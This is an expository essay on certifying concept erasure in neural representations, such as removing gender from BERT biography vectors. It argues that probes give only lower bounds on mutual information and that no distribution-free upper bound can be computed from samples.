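# Upper Bounds on Mutual Information as Certificates of Concept Erasure

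## What does it mean for a concept to be gone from a representation?

Concept erasure techniques in machine learning aim to remove one chosen attribute, or "concept", such as a person's gender, from a model's internal representation of an input while leaving the rest as intact as possible. The representation is a vector, or list of numbers. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) ask whether, given a set of vectors and the attribute's value for each, one can find a function whose outputs no longer predict the attribute but keep most of the information in the vectors.

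Fairness and privacy are two reasons to want such a function. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) mentions a company that wants to screen résumés without using the candidate's gender, and a data distributor that wants to sell representations without revealing the gender or race of the people behind them. Researchers who study how models work also erase concepts, to see how much a model relied on them. All of these users need a definition of "gone" to tell whether the concept has really gone.

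### Gender in a short biography

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Their classifiers predicted a person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which names the job. In the paper's invented example, the classifier's text about a nurse named Nancy Lee starts with "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998". The gender label is binary and comes from the pronouns, and the researchers warn that it leaves out people who do not fit either value. Anything one proves about erasure on this dataset concerns that recorded label.

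De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to hide gender from occupation classifiers by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms". The classifiers stayed about as accurate overall, and the gap between how often they recognised women and men in the same job narrowed but did not close. For the neural network, deleting these words only reduced the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women from 0.82 to 0.74. The paper compares the deletion to a blind orchestra audition in which the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes behind the curtain.

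Concept erasure intervenes one step later, on the numbers that a model computes from the text. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, ran each biography through BERT, a language model from Google, and kept one vector from its last layer, at a special marker that opens the text. The vector has 768 entries. Call it the original activation, X. The gender label is the concept label, C, and whatever the erasure step releases in place of X is the erased representation, Z. (Papers in this field often use Z for the concept instead, or A, so their formulas need translating.)

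To find out whether X contains gender, one trains a probe, a classifier that predicts C from the vector. Saillenfest and Lemberger's probe, a small neural network, got gender right for 99.4% of biographies before erasure. Their erasure method projects the vectors onto a lower-dimensional subspace, chosen so that the clouds of points for men and women coincide. With 50 dimensions left, a freshly trained probe scored 54.1%, against 53.5% for a baseline that ignores the vector. The other methods and settings they compared scored between about 56% and 59%. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 54.1% with 50 dimensions, but only to 65.5% with 150, where the gender probe scored 55.9%. A newer method in *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) keeps occupation accuracy at 70.2% and reportedly brings the gender probe down to the baseline.

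These results hold for the probes in question, but another probe might do better. The information might even be present in a form that no probe could practically use. Belrose and colleagues (2023) point out in *LEACE* that an activation could, in the worst case, encode a concept cryptographically. The definition therefore has to depend on the joint distribution of Z and C rather than on any particular classifier.

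### Entropy, mutual information, KL divergence and total variation

C, X and Z are random variables whose values come from drawing a biography at random and computing the rest. We mainly need four quantities. Logarithms are to base 2, so the units are bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For continuous vectors, integrals over densities replace the sums.

**Entropy** is the uncertainty in a variable before one has seen anything else:

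H(C) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If both genders are equally common, H(C) = 1 bit.
If the split is 53.5% to 46.5%, H(C) = 0.996 bits.

**Mutual information** is the average drop in that uncertainty once one sees Z:

I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z)

H(C|Z) is the entropy of C that remains once Z is known, averaged over the values of Z. Suppose C is a fair coin flip and Z is a copy of C that is wrong 10% of the time. Then H(C|Z) = 0.469 bits, and I(Z;C) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

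**KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log [P(z)/Q(z)]

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.737 bits, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The 0.531 that turned up twice is no accident. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, define mutual information as a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. An equivalent form matters more here:

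I(Z;C) = Σ p(c) D(p(z|c) ‖ p(z))

Mutual information measures how far the distribution of Z among biographies with label c is from the distribution of Z among all biographies, averaged over the labels. In the noisy-copy example, the distribution of Z is (0.9, 0.1) for one value of C, (0.1, 0.9) for the other and (0.5, 0.5) overall. The KL divergence from the overall distribution is 0.531 bits for both values of C, so the mutual information is also 0.531 bits.

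**Total variation distance** is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event E:

TV(P,Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The total variation distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. It is a difference of probabilities, so it has no unit and ranges from 0 to 1.

For a two-valued concept, the total variation (TV) between P₁ and P₀, the distributions of Z under the two labels, determines the best balanced accuracy a probe can reach. A probe outputs 1 when Z falls in some region E and 0 otherwise, so it is right on a share P₁(E) of class 1 and 1 − P₀(E) of class 0. Its balanced accuracy is the average of these, ½(1 + P₁(E) − P₀(E)), and the best choice of E makes this ½(1 + TV). In the example that is 90%, which a probe reaches by outputting the noisy copy.

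### Why no later computation can add information

Erasure produces Z from X, perhaps with some random noise added, without using the label C. Z is therefore independent of C given X, which is written as the chain C → X → Z. The arrows show dependence and do not imply that gender causes the text.

The chain doesn't hold for every method, so it is worth checking. People use labels to fit an erasure function, but once the function is frozen and applied to new biographies, it takes only X as input. Chowdhury and colleagues assume this so that erasure also works on unlabeled examples. The ideal function in *MUtE* violates this assumption because it treats each input according to its true class. Saillenfest's practical version predicts the class from X, which restores the chain.

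The data processing inequality says that along such a chain

I(Z;C) ≤ I(X;C)

The proof takes two expansions of one quantity, the information that X and Z together hold about C. One can count X first and then whatever Z adds, or the other way round:

I(X,Z;C) = I(X;C) + I(Z;C|X) = I(Z;C) + I(X;C|Z)

I(Z;C|X) is the mutual information of Z and C at a fixed value of X, averaged over X. Both expansions split the total drop in the entropy of C from learning X and Z into two successive drops. The Markov chain makes I(Z;C|X) zero, and I(X;C|Z) cannot be negative, so I(Z;C) is at most I(X;C).

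The argument holds for any computation from X to Z, and likewise for any computation on Z. A probe's guess is a computation on Z, and so is anything a downstream model does with Z if it receives nothing else about the input. None of these can contain more information about C than I(Z;C), so an upper bound on I(Z;C) applies to every probe, including those that nobody has trained yet.

If the step from X to Z is exactly invertible, the inequality holds in both directions and the step has removed no information, however badly a probe then performs. Saillenfest and Lemberger make a similar criticism of two earlier nonlinear methods, which learn invertible functions that become only nearly non-invertible during training.

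### Perfect and approximate erasure

Chowdhury and colleagues call erasure perfect when

I(Z;C) = 0

Saillenfest's *MUtE* requires Z to have the same distribution for every value of C, which is equivalent to zero mutual information between Z and C. Mutual information is an average of the divergences D(p(z|c)‖p(z)) over the labels. None of these can be negative, so the average is zero exactly when p(z|c) = p(z) for every label that occurs. After perfect erasure, the vectors of men's and women's biographies therefore have the same distribution, and a probe for gender can do no better than ignore them. Linear erasure has a weaker goal, that the vectors have the same average for every label, and this defends only against linear probes.

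A function that maps every biography to the same vector erases the concept perfectly, and so does one that outputs pure noise, but both also discard all other information about the input. The usual formulation therefore maximizes I(Z;X) subject to a limit on I(Z;C). For variables with finitely many values, Chowdhury and colleagues show that a perfectly erased representation can keep at most H(X|C) of information about X, the uncertainty about X that remains once one knows the label.

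In practice one settles for approximate erasure,

I(Z;C) ≤ ε

for some small ε. How small it should be depends on what a probe could do with the remainder. Polyanskiy and Wu prove Pinsker's inequality, which in bits reads D(P‖Q) ≥ 2.89 · TV(P,Q)². When the two labels are equally common, P₀ and P₁ each lie half of TV(P₀,P₁) from the overall distribution of Z, and the inequality gives I(Z;C) ≥ 0.72 · TV(P₀,P₁)². Read backwards, this caps every probe's accuracy. A leak of at most 0.1 bits allows no more than about 69%, 0.01 bits about 56%, and 0.001 bits about 52%. The square root is unkind here: a leak that is 1% of the maximum still leaves room for a probe six points above chance.

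The mutual information I(C;Z) is at most H(C), because H(C|Z) cannot be negative. A concept with K values has at most log K bits of entropy, so a two-valued concept can leak at most 1 bit and the 28 occupations at most 4.81. These limits hold whatever the size of the activation. A continuous variable can have infinite mutual information with itself, as Polyanskiy and Wu show for the normal distribution, but it can carry at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no label. An upper bound of 1.3 bits on the gender information left in Z would therefore be true but useless, because the maximum is already 1 bit.

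### Two signs and their comparison

A representation can determine a concept even when each part of it, inspected alone, gives no information about that concept. For example, let Z consist of two signs, S₁ and S₂, each set to +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin flip. Let C be 1 if the signs differ and 0 if they agree, so that C is their exclusive or (XOR).

| S₁ | S₂ | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
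| +1 | +1 | 0 | ¼ |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | ¼ |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | ¼ |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | ¼ |

S₁ is +1 in half the rows with C = 0 and in half the rows with C = 1, so I(S₁;C) = 0. The same holds for S₂. Together, the two signs determine C, so H(C|Z) = 0 and I(Z;C) = 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued concept. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* use the same construction to show that conditioning can raise mutual information, since S₂ alone gives no information about C but gives a full bit once S₁ is known.

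Checking Z one coordinate at a time would reveal no trace of C. Comparing averages wouldn't either, because the mean of Z is (0, 0) for both values of C. A logistic-regression probe, which uses a weighted sum of the two signs, does best by giving both zero weight. But a probe that multiplies the signs predicts C correctly every time.

Anyone who knows the rule can easily erase the concept here. If the pair is the original activation X, releasing only S₁ erases the concept perfectly and keeps one of X's two bits, which is exactly the limit H(X|C).

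## Why does proof of erasure need an upper bound?

Suppose an auditor runs a logistic-regression probe on the pair of signs whose product gives away the concept. The probe scores 50%, so the auditor reports that the concept is gone, although Z still determines C completely. A better probe would have avoided this mistake, but any probe can only show that I(Z;C) is at least some amount, while erasure means that it is at most some small ε. A lower bound of 0 bits is true of every representation, including one that leaks everything.

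### What a probe's loss measures

After seeing a vector z, a probe assigns a probability q(c|z) to each label c. Its loss is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log q for the true label:

H_q(C|Z) = −E[log q(C|Z)]

E stands for the average over inputs. Let p(c|z) be the true probability of label c among inputs whose vector is z. Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

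H_q(C|Z) = −E[log p(C|Z)] + E[log (p(C|Z) / q(C|Z))] = H(C|Z) + E[D(p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z))]

The extra term is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so a probe's cross-entropy is never below H(C|Z). Subtracting both from H(C) gives

I(Z;C) ≥ H(C) − H_q(C|Z)

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, published in 2003. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives it for probes and concludes that one should always pick the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. The bound is unusually convenient for concept labels because C has only a handful of values, so one can estimate H(C), which is generally hard to know, from their frequencies. The loss has to come from held-out data, because an overfitted probe's training loss can fall below H(C|Z). Even the held-out loss is an estimate with sampling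 error.

The noisy copy from before, which is wrong 10% of the time, shows how large the gap can be. Its mutual information with C is 0.531 bits. The four probes below all guess that C equals the copy, so each is right 90% of the time. They differ only in the probability they assign to that guess.

| Probability on the guess | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on I(Z;C) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
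| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.053 |
| 0.6 | 0.795 | 0.205 | 0.326 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.529 |

The overconfident probe in the last row is right nine times out of ten, yet the leak estimated from its loss alone is almost zero. We can compute the gap between this estimate and the true leak only because we made up the distribution. For real activations, the gap depends on the unknown p(c|z), so one probe's high loss could mean either that Z contains little information about C or that q is a poor match for p.

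Reporting the drop in a probe's bound from X to Z does not help either. Pimentel and colleagues had this problem when they compared BERT's embeddings with a stripped-down control version of them. The control cannot contain more information than the embeddings, but the estimated difference can be negative because it is a difference between two lower bounds. For erasure, the apparent removal equals the true removal plus the probe's gap on Z minus its gap on X, where the gap is how far the bound falls below the true information. If the erased vectors are harder for that kind of probe, so that its gap is larger on Z, the drop overstates how much information was removed.

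### Pushing a lower bound down

Three widely used neural estimators of mutual information, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, are also based on lower bounds, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) explains. Training an encoder to make such a bound small can therefore remove information or only widen the gap between the bound and the true mutual information, and we can't tell which happened from the bound's value alone.

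Let A be the concept written as a sign (+1 for C = 0, −1 for C = 1) and let S be an unrelated fair coin flip, also written as a sign. If Z = (A, S), a linear probe can read C from the first entry, and its lower bound on I(Z;C) can be made arbitrarily close to 1 bit. If Z is instead (S, A·S), the two entries agree exactly when C = 0, as in the XOR example, and the best linear probe gives a bound of 0. But multiplying these entries gives back A, so the change is invertible and I(Z;C) is still 1 bit.

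Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, give this mismatch as their reason for minimising an upper bound. In practice, MINE's estimate from a finite batch is strictly neither an upper nor a lower bound, as Poole and colleagues show. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, used images to test whether several estimators satisfy properties that mutual information must have, such as being zero for independent variables and never increasing when a variable is processed further. None passed all the tests, and those that model the densities separately did badly when the true information was low, as it would be after successful erasure.

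Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found this gap in a real text encoder. They trained a small neural network to predict sentiment from tweets, together with an adversary, a classifier that predicts the author's race from the encoder's output. They reversed the sign of the adversary's gradients before passing them to the encoder, so training changed the encoder to make the adversary worse. The race labels came from a model that used location and vocabulary, so they largely track dialect. The classes were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%.

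After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which looks like perfect erasure. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Across four pairings of task and attribute, fresh classifiers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%, while the adversaries scored near 50%. Without an adversary, the range had been 59.4% to 71.5%, so adversarial training did remove some information about the attributes.

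Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out the possibility that the encoder had erased the attribute on its training data and only failed to generalise. Fresh classifiers tested on a held-out tenth of the training tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. A stronger adversary helped only partly. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units (the fresh classifier had 300), raised its weight in the loss, and used up to five adversaries at once, which brought accuracy on race down to 54.8%. With ten adversaries, the model no longer learned the main task. I think the adversary scored near chance because it had adapted to earlier versions of an encoder that kept changing, though Elazar and Goldberg called the gap between the adversary and the fresh classifier surprising and suspected that rare words accounted for part of it.

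### From bits to accuracy

A short argument converts an upper bound on I(Z;C) into the highest accuracy that any probe can reach. Let a probe guess a two-valued concept from Z and be wrong with probability e. Write h(e) = −e log e − (1−e) log(1−e) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The guess is a computation on Z, so C is at least as uncertain given the guess as it is given Z. Once one knows the guess, learning C amounts to learning whether the guess was wrong, and the uncertainty about that is at most h(e). So H(C|Z) ≤ h(e), which is Fano's inequality for two values. If both values are equally common, H(C) is 1 bit and

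I(Z;C) ≥ 1 − h(e)

Suppose now that someone has proved I(Z;C) ≤ ε. Then h(e) ≥ 1 − ε, which keeps the error rate close to one half.

| Proven upper bound (bits) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89.0% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% |
| 0.01 | 55.9% |
| 0.001 | 51.9% |
| 0.0001 | 50.6% |

These caps on probe accuracy are slightly tighter than the ones from Pinsker's inequality, and they are the tightest that mutual information alone can give. For example, a copy of C that is wrong 44.1% of the time carries 0.01 bits about C, and a probe that outputs the copy is right 55.9% of the time, which equals the cap.

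For an unbalanced concept, H(C) replaces the 1. In the biographies, where 53.5% of people have the more common gender label, a leak of 0.01 bits allows an accuracy of up to 56.8%. Concepts with more than two values need the general form of Fano's inequality, and the same number of bits can then allow a larger relative improvement over guessing. With 28 equally common values, 0.1 bits allows an accuracy of up to 12.3%, more than three times the 3.6% from guessing.

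The formula also turns a measured accuracy into a lower bound on the leak. Elazar and Goldberg's 56.0% corresponds to a leak of at least 0.010 bits, and 59.7% to at least 0.027, if those scores hold for the whole population. The gender probe that scored 54.1% on Saillenfest and Lemberger's erased biographies shows only that the leak is at least about 0.0013 bits, so it could be anywhere from there up to the maximum of 0.996.

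By the data processing inequality, the cap also covers every later computation on Z, but only for one vector at a time. One of Elazar and Goldberg's datasets has up to 1,000 tweets per author. If each tweet's vector leaks 0.01 bits about the author's gender, and the vectors are independent given gender, 100 of them together may leak up to 1 bit. With 101 noisy copies of the kind just described, a majority vote is right about 88% of the time. Without independence, the total can be even larger, as in the XOR example, where the two signs together reveal everything though neither reveals anything alone. For the same reason, the certificate does not cover someone who already has other information about the input.

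### A theorem that starts from independence

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) shows how easily a guarantee of erasure can assume what it is meant to prove. The method trains an encoder that turns X into Z and a decoder that rebuilds X from Z and the label C. Because the decoder receives the label separately, Z does not need to contain it. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the dependence between Z and C, measured by HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. With suitable kernels (functions that score how similar two points are), HSIC over the whole population is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

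Their theorem assumes that the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, that Z is independent of C in the population, and that X is an invertible function of C and some other factor independent of C. From this they derive I(X;Z) = H(X|C), so Z keeps as much information about X as any perfectly erased representation can. They call such a representation "perfectly nonlinearly guarded", which means that I(Z;C) = 0 and that no other deterministic representation with this property keeps more information about X. Since the theorem assumes that Z is independent of C, it proves only the second condition.

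Simai and colleagues write that training uses finite-sample estimates and may not reach the ideal conditions, and they check the outcome with nonlinear probes and a dependence test on held-out data. On the biographies, three additional kinds of probe recovered gender with accuracies between 54.3% and 56.8%, compared with a majority baseline of 53.7%. Profession accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%, considerably better than earlier nonlinear methods achieved at a similar level of gender leakage.

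The dependence test is more revealing. For two datasets of tweets labelled by dialect, it compared the HSIC between the erased vectors and the labels with the values expected by chance, which were estimated by shuffling the labels 500 times. The test was run on 20 separate subsamples at each sample size with a 5% false alarm rate, so if the vectors and labels were independent, about one test in 20 should reject independence.

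| Held-out examples per test | Rejections, mention dataset | Rejections, sentiment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the original BERT vectors, the test rejected independence every time, even with 1,000 examples. Erasure made the dependence much harder to detect, but at 5,000 examples the test still finds it in half or more of the subsamples, so the trained representations do not satisfy the theorem's independence premise. With only 1,000 examples, erasure would have appeared successful. A test's failure to reject independence does not prove erasure, just as a probe's failure to predict the concept does not, and samples alone cannot prove it without further assumptions.

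HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on one dataset and 67 on the other, but these factors can't be converted into bits. Simai and colleagues prove that, for fixed Gaussian kernels, no function converts HSIC into mutual information, because multiplying Z by a small number shrinks HSIC towards zero without changing the mutual information. They normalise the vectors during training to block this particular shortcut. A large fall in HSIC is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't give a value for ε.

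Similarly, Saillenfest's guarantee for *MUtE* holds if a predictor recovers the concept from X without error. His analysis shows that each misclassified vector hinders matching the class distributions. He describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge.

### Are strong probes enough in practice?

One could reply that real adversaries train classifiers too. If the auditor's probes are as good as theirs, a probe's failure to recover the concept is a fair predictor that the adversary will also fail. This objection has some merit. Elazar and Goldberg found their leak with just a second classifier, and current practice is stricter. Simai and colleagues use a probe with five hidden layers, train it from several starting points and report the highest score. Statistical limits don't prevent good lower bounds here either. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual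 Information*, proved that no distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound from N samples can exceed the order of ln N, but a two-valued concept has at most 1 bit to find.

The prediction is reliable only to the extent that the auditor's probes and data match the adversary's, though. Different probes reached different accuracies on the same vectors. On the mention dataset, where chance is about 50%, a four-layer network got 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a vote among nearest neighbours 57.3%. An auditor who used only the network would have missed most of the leak. The adversary may also have more data, which can change the result considerably, as the rejections at 5,000 examples show.

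Someone who knows the erasure method may also be able to undo it. In a separate experiment, Simai and colleagues took internal states from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, labelled by whether the prompt was toxic, and applied MiMiC, an earlier technique that shifts the states of one class to match the mean and covariance of the other. Newly trained probes recovered toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8% on the original states. Anyone who knows the published map could apply its inverse, and when the researchers did so, the probes' accuracy rose to 84.9%.

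Strong probes may well be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a particular downstream classifier still relies on gender, because the researcher can test that classifier directly. But a data distributor who sells the vectors needs an upper bound, because they don't know who will attack the vectors or with what, and they can't take the vectors back.

### Does information that nobody can extract do harm?

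The other objection is that mutual information ignores how hard information is to extract, so a certificate in bits may require removing information that no one could ever use. Pimentel and colleagues argue that if no two sentences share the same embeddings, BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentences do. By this measure, BERT has done nothing to make the property more accessible, and they call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction". In erasure, the same measure counts an encrypted gender label inside Z in full, even if nobody without the key can use it.

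I(Z;C) can therefore be large when the practical risk is small, and the lack of a certificate does not prove harm. But the claim that nobody can extract the concept covers all possible extractors, so failed attempts cannot prove it, just as they cannot prove that I(Z;C) is small. Cryptographers support such claims with a stated hardness assumption and a secret key. An erased activation usually has neither, and an ordinary classifier recovered the concept despite the scrambling in Elazar and Goldberg's encoder.

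The objection does justify a weaker target. One can specify a set of probes, such as all linear probes, and prove that none of them performs better than a stated level. This guarantee does not cover information that only stronger probes could extract, but it is still an upper bound on the best performance within the set.

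## Can an upper bound be computed from samples alone?

No useful upper bound can be computed from samples alone if Z is continuous and the auditor assumes nothing else about the data. Any procedure that gives a valid upper bound for every possible distribution must return about H(C) nearly every time, even when erasure has worked perfectly. For a binary concept, H(C) is at most 1 bit, which the auditor knew without any samples. The proof uses little more than coin flips and the birthday problem.

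### What a distribution-free bound has to achieve

Suppose the auditor has n independent draws of (Z, C) from an unknown distribution P, and a procedure U that turns them into a number. The procedure may train neural networks, split the data or use random numbers. It is a distribution-free upper confidence bound at level 1 − δ if

P(U ≥ I(Z;C)) ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution P of (Z, C)

With δ = 0.05, the upper bound must be at least as large as the true mutual information in at least 95% of audits. The sample size is fixed first, and this guarantee must then hold for every distribution the data could come from. Some estimators converge to the true mutual information for any fixed distribution as n grows, but this property is weaker because the n they need depends on the distribution, which the auditor doesn't know.

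A procedure that ignores the data and always returns the maximum possible mutual information, 1 bit for a two-valued concept, gives a valid upper bound. The question is whether any other procedure can give a tighter one.

### A rule hidden in small cells

Let P₀ be a distribution with perfect erasure, where Z is continuous and C is a fair coin flip independent of Z. The true leak is 0, so a useful U would usually return a small value.

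We can now construct a rival joint distribution of Z and C. We divide the space of Z into M cells that each have probability 1/M, for example by slicing along one coordinate. Since Z is continuous, this works for any M. We label each cell by a fair coin flip and let C be the label of the cell that contains Z. The distribution of Z has not changed, but Z now determines C, so H(C|Z) = 0 and I(Z;C) = H(C). When M is large, about half the cells have each label, so I(Z;C) is about 1 bit.

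Draw n samples from the rival, with fresh coin flips for the cells each time. If the n vectors fall in n different cells, their labels are n separate coin flips that have nothing to do with the vectors. The labels under P₀ are exactly like that too. The two kinds of dataset can therefore differ only when at least two vectors share a cell. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of vectors, and each pair shares a cell with probability 1/M, so

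P(some cell is shared) ≤ n(n−1)/(2M)

U has to be valid for every labelling of the cells, and so it is also valid on average over labellings. On data from the rival it must therefore return about 1 bit with probability at least 1 − δ. Data from P₀ look the same except with the small probability above, which gives

P₀(U ≥ about 1 bit) ≥ 1 − δ − n(n−1)/(2M)

The auditor's procedure does not depend on M, so we can make M as large as we like. The last term then vanishes, and H(C) approaches 1 bit as the number of cells grows. So with probability at least 1 − δ, U returns at least 1 bit, although the true leak is 0. U can return less with probability at most δ, and a procedure can do this without using the data. For example, a procedure that returns 0 in a random 5% of audits and 1 bit in the others is valid at the 95% level.

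The same argument works when Z holds some information about C. We give each cell a random threshold between 0 and 1 and set C = 1 wherever the true probability p(1|z) exceeds it. Samples from different cells again have exactly the distribution they had before, and Z again determines C. A valid bound must therefore return at least H(C) with probability 1 − δ for every distribution with continuous Z. For gender in the biographies, H(C) is 0.996 bits, which one can compute from the label counts alone.

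The rival also has the same distribution of Z, so even unlimited unlabeled activations would not help the auditor. The weights of the erasure function would not help either if the function is deterministic, because each cell of Z then corresponds to a set of inputs, and the rival is a population in which the label depends on which set the input belongs to.

### Ten thousand samples and a trillion cells

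With n = 10,000 and M = 10¹², there are 49,995,000 pairs of vectors, and the chance that at least one pair shares a cell is at most 0.00005. A 95% upper bound must therefore return almost 1 bit in at least 94.995% of audits of perfectly erased data.

Probes do no better on the rival distribution. A held-out vector has at most a 10,000/10¹² chance, or one in 100 million, of falling in a cell that appears in the training data. Otherwise, the training data contain no information about its label, which was set by a coin flip. Linear probes, deep networks and nearest-neighbour votes therefore all score 50%, up to sampling error. Someone with the list of cells and labels would score 100%, and the labels take up only 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes.

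More data would not solve this problem. With about 1.2 million samples, it becomes more likely than not that two fall in the same cell, but the auditor doesn't know where the cells are. Even if two vectors in the same cell had the same label, that would be weak evidence, because their labels would match half the time by chance. For any sample size, there is also a rival distribution with more cells.

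The argument still applies to vectors stored on a computer, even though they can take only finitely many values. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each has 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible values, and the argument used only 10¹². Valid intervals do exist when the values are few enough for the samples to cover them, as *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) shows for two variables with finitely many values.

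### Rare events

The hidden-cell construction for a concept label comes from *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020), which applies it to consistent estimators, those that converge to the true value as the sample grows. For any such estimator and large enough n, there is a labelling of the cells for which the estimator almost always returns nearly 0 although the leak is log K, the maximum for K labels. The earlier result about upper bounds follows from requiring validity instead of consistency.

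Their main theorem concerns differential entropy, h(p) = −∫ p log p, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. It covers any family of densities that contains all mixtures of its members and in which entropy is unbounded. For any estimator, sample size, tolerance and probability δ > 0, the family contains a density for which the estimate falls within the tolerance of the true entropy with probability at most δ.

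The proof takes a density on which the estimator usually returns something near a fixed value and mixes in, with probability at most δ/(2n), a density with very different entropy. Most samples of size n contain no points from this second density, so the estimator still returns its usual value, although the true entropy is now far from it. The argument applies even to the set of all densities on the unit cube [0,1]ᴷ, so knowing the range of the data is not enough.

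For mutual information, Pichler and colleagues give an example with two continuous variables. X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is usually an independent draw from the same distribution. With a small probability ε, however, Y is −(X + W), where W is noise between 0 and e^(−a). Those rare cases make the mutual information at least aε nats, because Y then determines X to within e^(−a). With n = 10,000 samples and ε = 0.0000025, at least 97.5% of datasets contain no rare case, so their X and Y values are drawn independently. If a = 4 million, the mutual information is still at least 10 nats.

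This example requires extreme precision, because the noise is at most e^(−4,000,000) wide. It also does little harm in concept erasure, because a fair yes-or-no label has 1 bit of entropy, so an event with probability 2.5 in a million can add only about 2.5 millionths of a bit to I(Z;C). The hidden cells are more dangerous because they leak the concept for every input, and the only thing the auditor cannot obtain is the rule for reading it.

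In Pichler and colleagues' example, a rare event missing from the samples raises the true mutual information from 0 to 10 nats. The online explainer *Why Any Distribution-Free Lower-Bound Estimator for Mutual Information Can't Beat ln N* says, in a section headed "Upper Bounds Are Fine", that an unseen rare event can only lower the true value, but this reasoning is about entropy.

The argument does not apply to the leak, I(Z;C). An upper bound on I(Z;C) requires a lower bound on H(C|Z), but a probe's loss gives only an upper bound on H(C|Z). McAllester adds that when H(C) and H(C|Z) are both estimated by cross-entropy, the difference between the estimates is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on I(Z;C).

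### Means and modes

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) shows this kind of impossibility for estimating a mean when we assume only that the mean exists. A lottery that has paid nothing in 10,000 draws could still have a one-in-a-million chance of paying a billion on each draw. Its mean payout would then be 1,000, but there would be a 99% chance of seeing no win in 10,000 draws.

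*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) gives the general result for any family of distributions that have finite means, include every real number as a mean, and stay in the family when mixed. If a confidence set contains the true mean with probability 95% for every distribution in the family, it also contains any other number with probability at least 95%, which makes it useless. As in the lottery example, mixing in a tiny share of something extreme can move the mean anywhere while leaving almost every sample unchanged.

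If the payouts are known to lie between 0 and 1, a rare event can barely change their mean, so ordinary confidence intervals work. Mutual information with a two-valued label already lies between 0 and 1 bit, but a nontrivial upper bound still cannot be computed from samples alone. This is because I(Z;C), unlike the mean, depends on how the labels are arranged at scales finer than any sample can resolve.

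Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) explains why the difficulty often affects only one direction. For example, a sample can show with 95% confidence that a density has at least three modes, or peaks. It generally can't also give an upper limit on the number of modes, because a peak can be too small to show up in the data. Donoho's procedure reports the smallest number of modes among all distributions close enough to the observed one.

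Mutual information has the same asymmetry. Assigning labels by very fine cells of the space can raise it from zero to a full bit while hardly changing the probability of any ordinary region. But no equally slight change can remove a leak that a probe has already exploited, because the probe's accuracy is the probability of an ordinary event. A held-out probe therefore gives a valid lower bound on the leak, but no comparable method gives an upper bound.

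McAllester's ln N limit hardly constrains lower bounds for a 1-bit label, since it still allows about 34 bits from 10,000 samples. A probe's lower bound may reach the 1-bit maximum with a few thousand examples, but a distribution-free upper bound cannot fall below that maximum at any sample size.

### What smoothness costs

Hidden cells need a sharp change of label at every boundary, so a natural remedy is to rule out sharp changes. Pichler and colleagues do this with a Lipschitz condition, under which the density at any two points differs by at most L times the distance between them, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates. They assume that L is known and that the data lie in a known bounded region, rescaled to the unit cube. If either L or the region is unknown, the impossibility theorem applies again.

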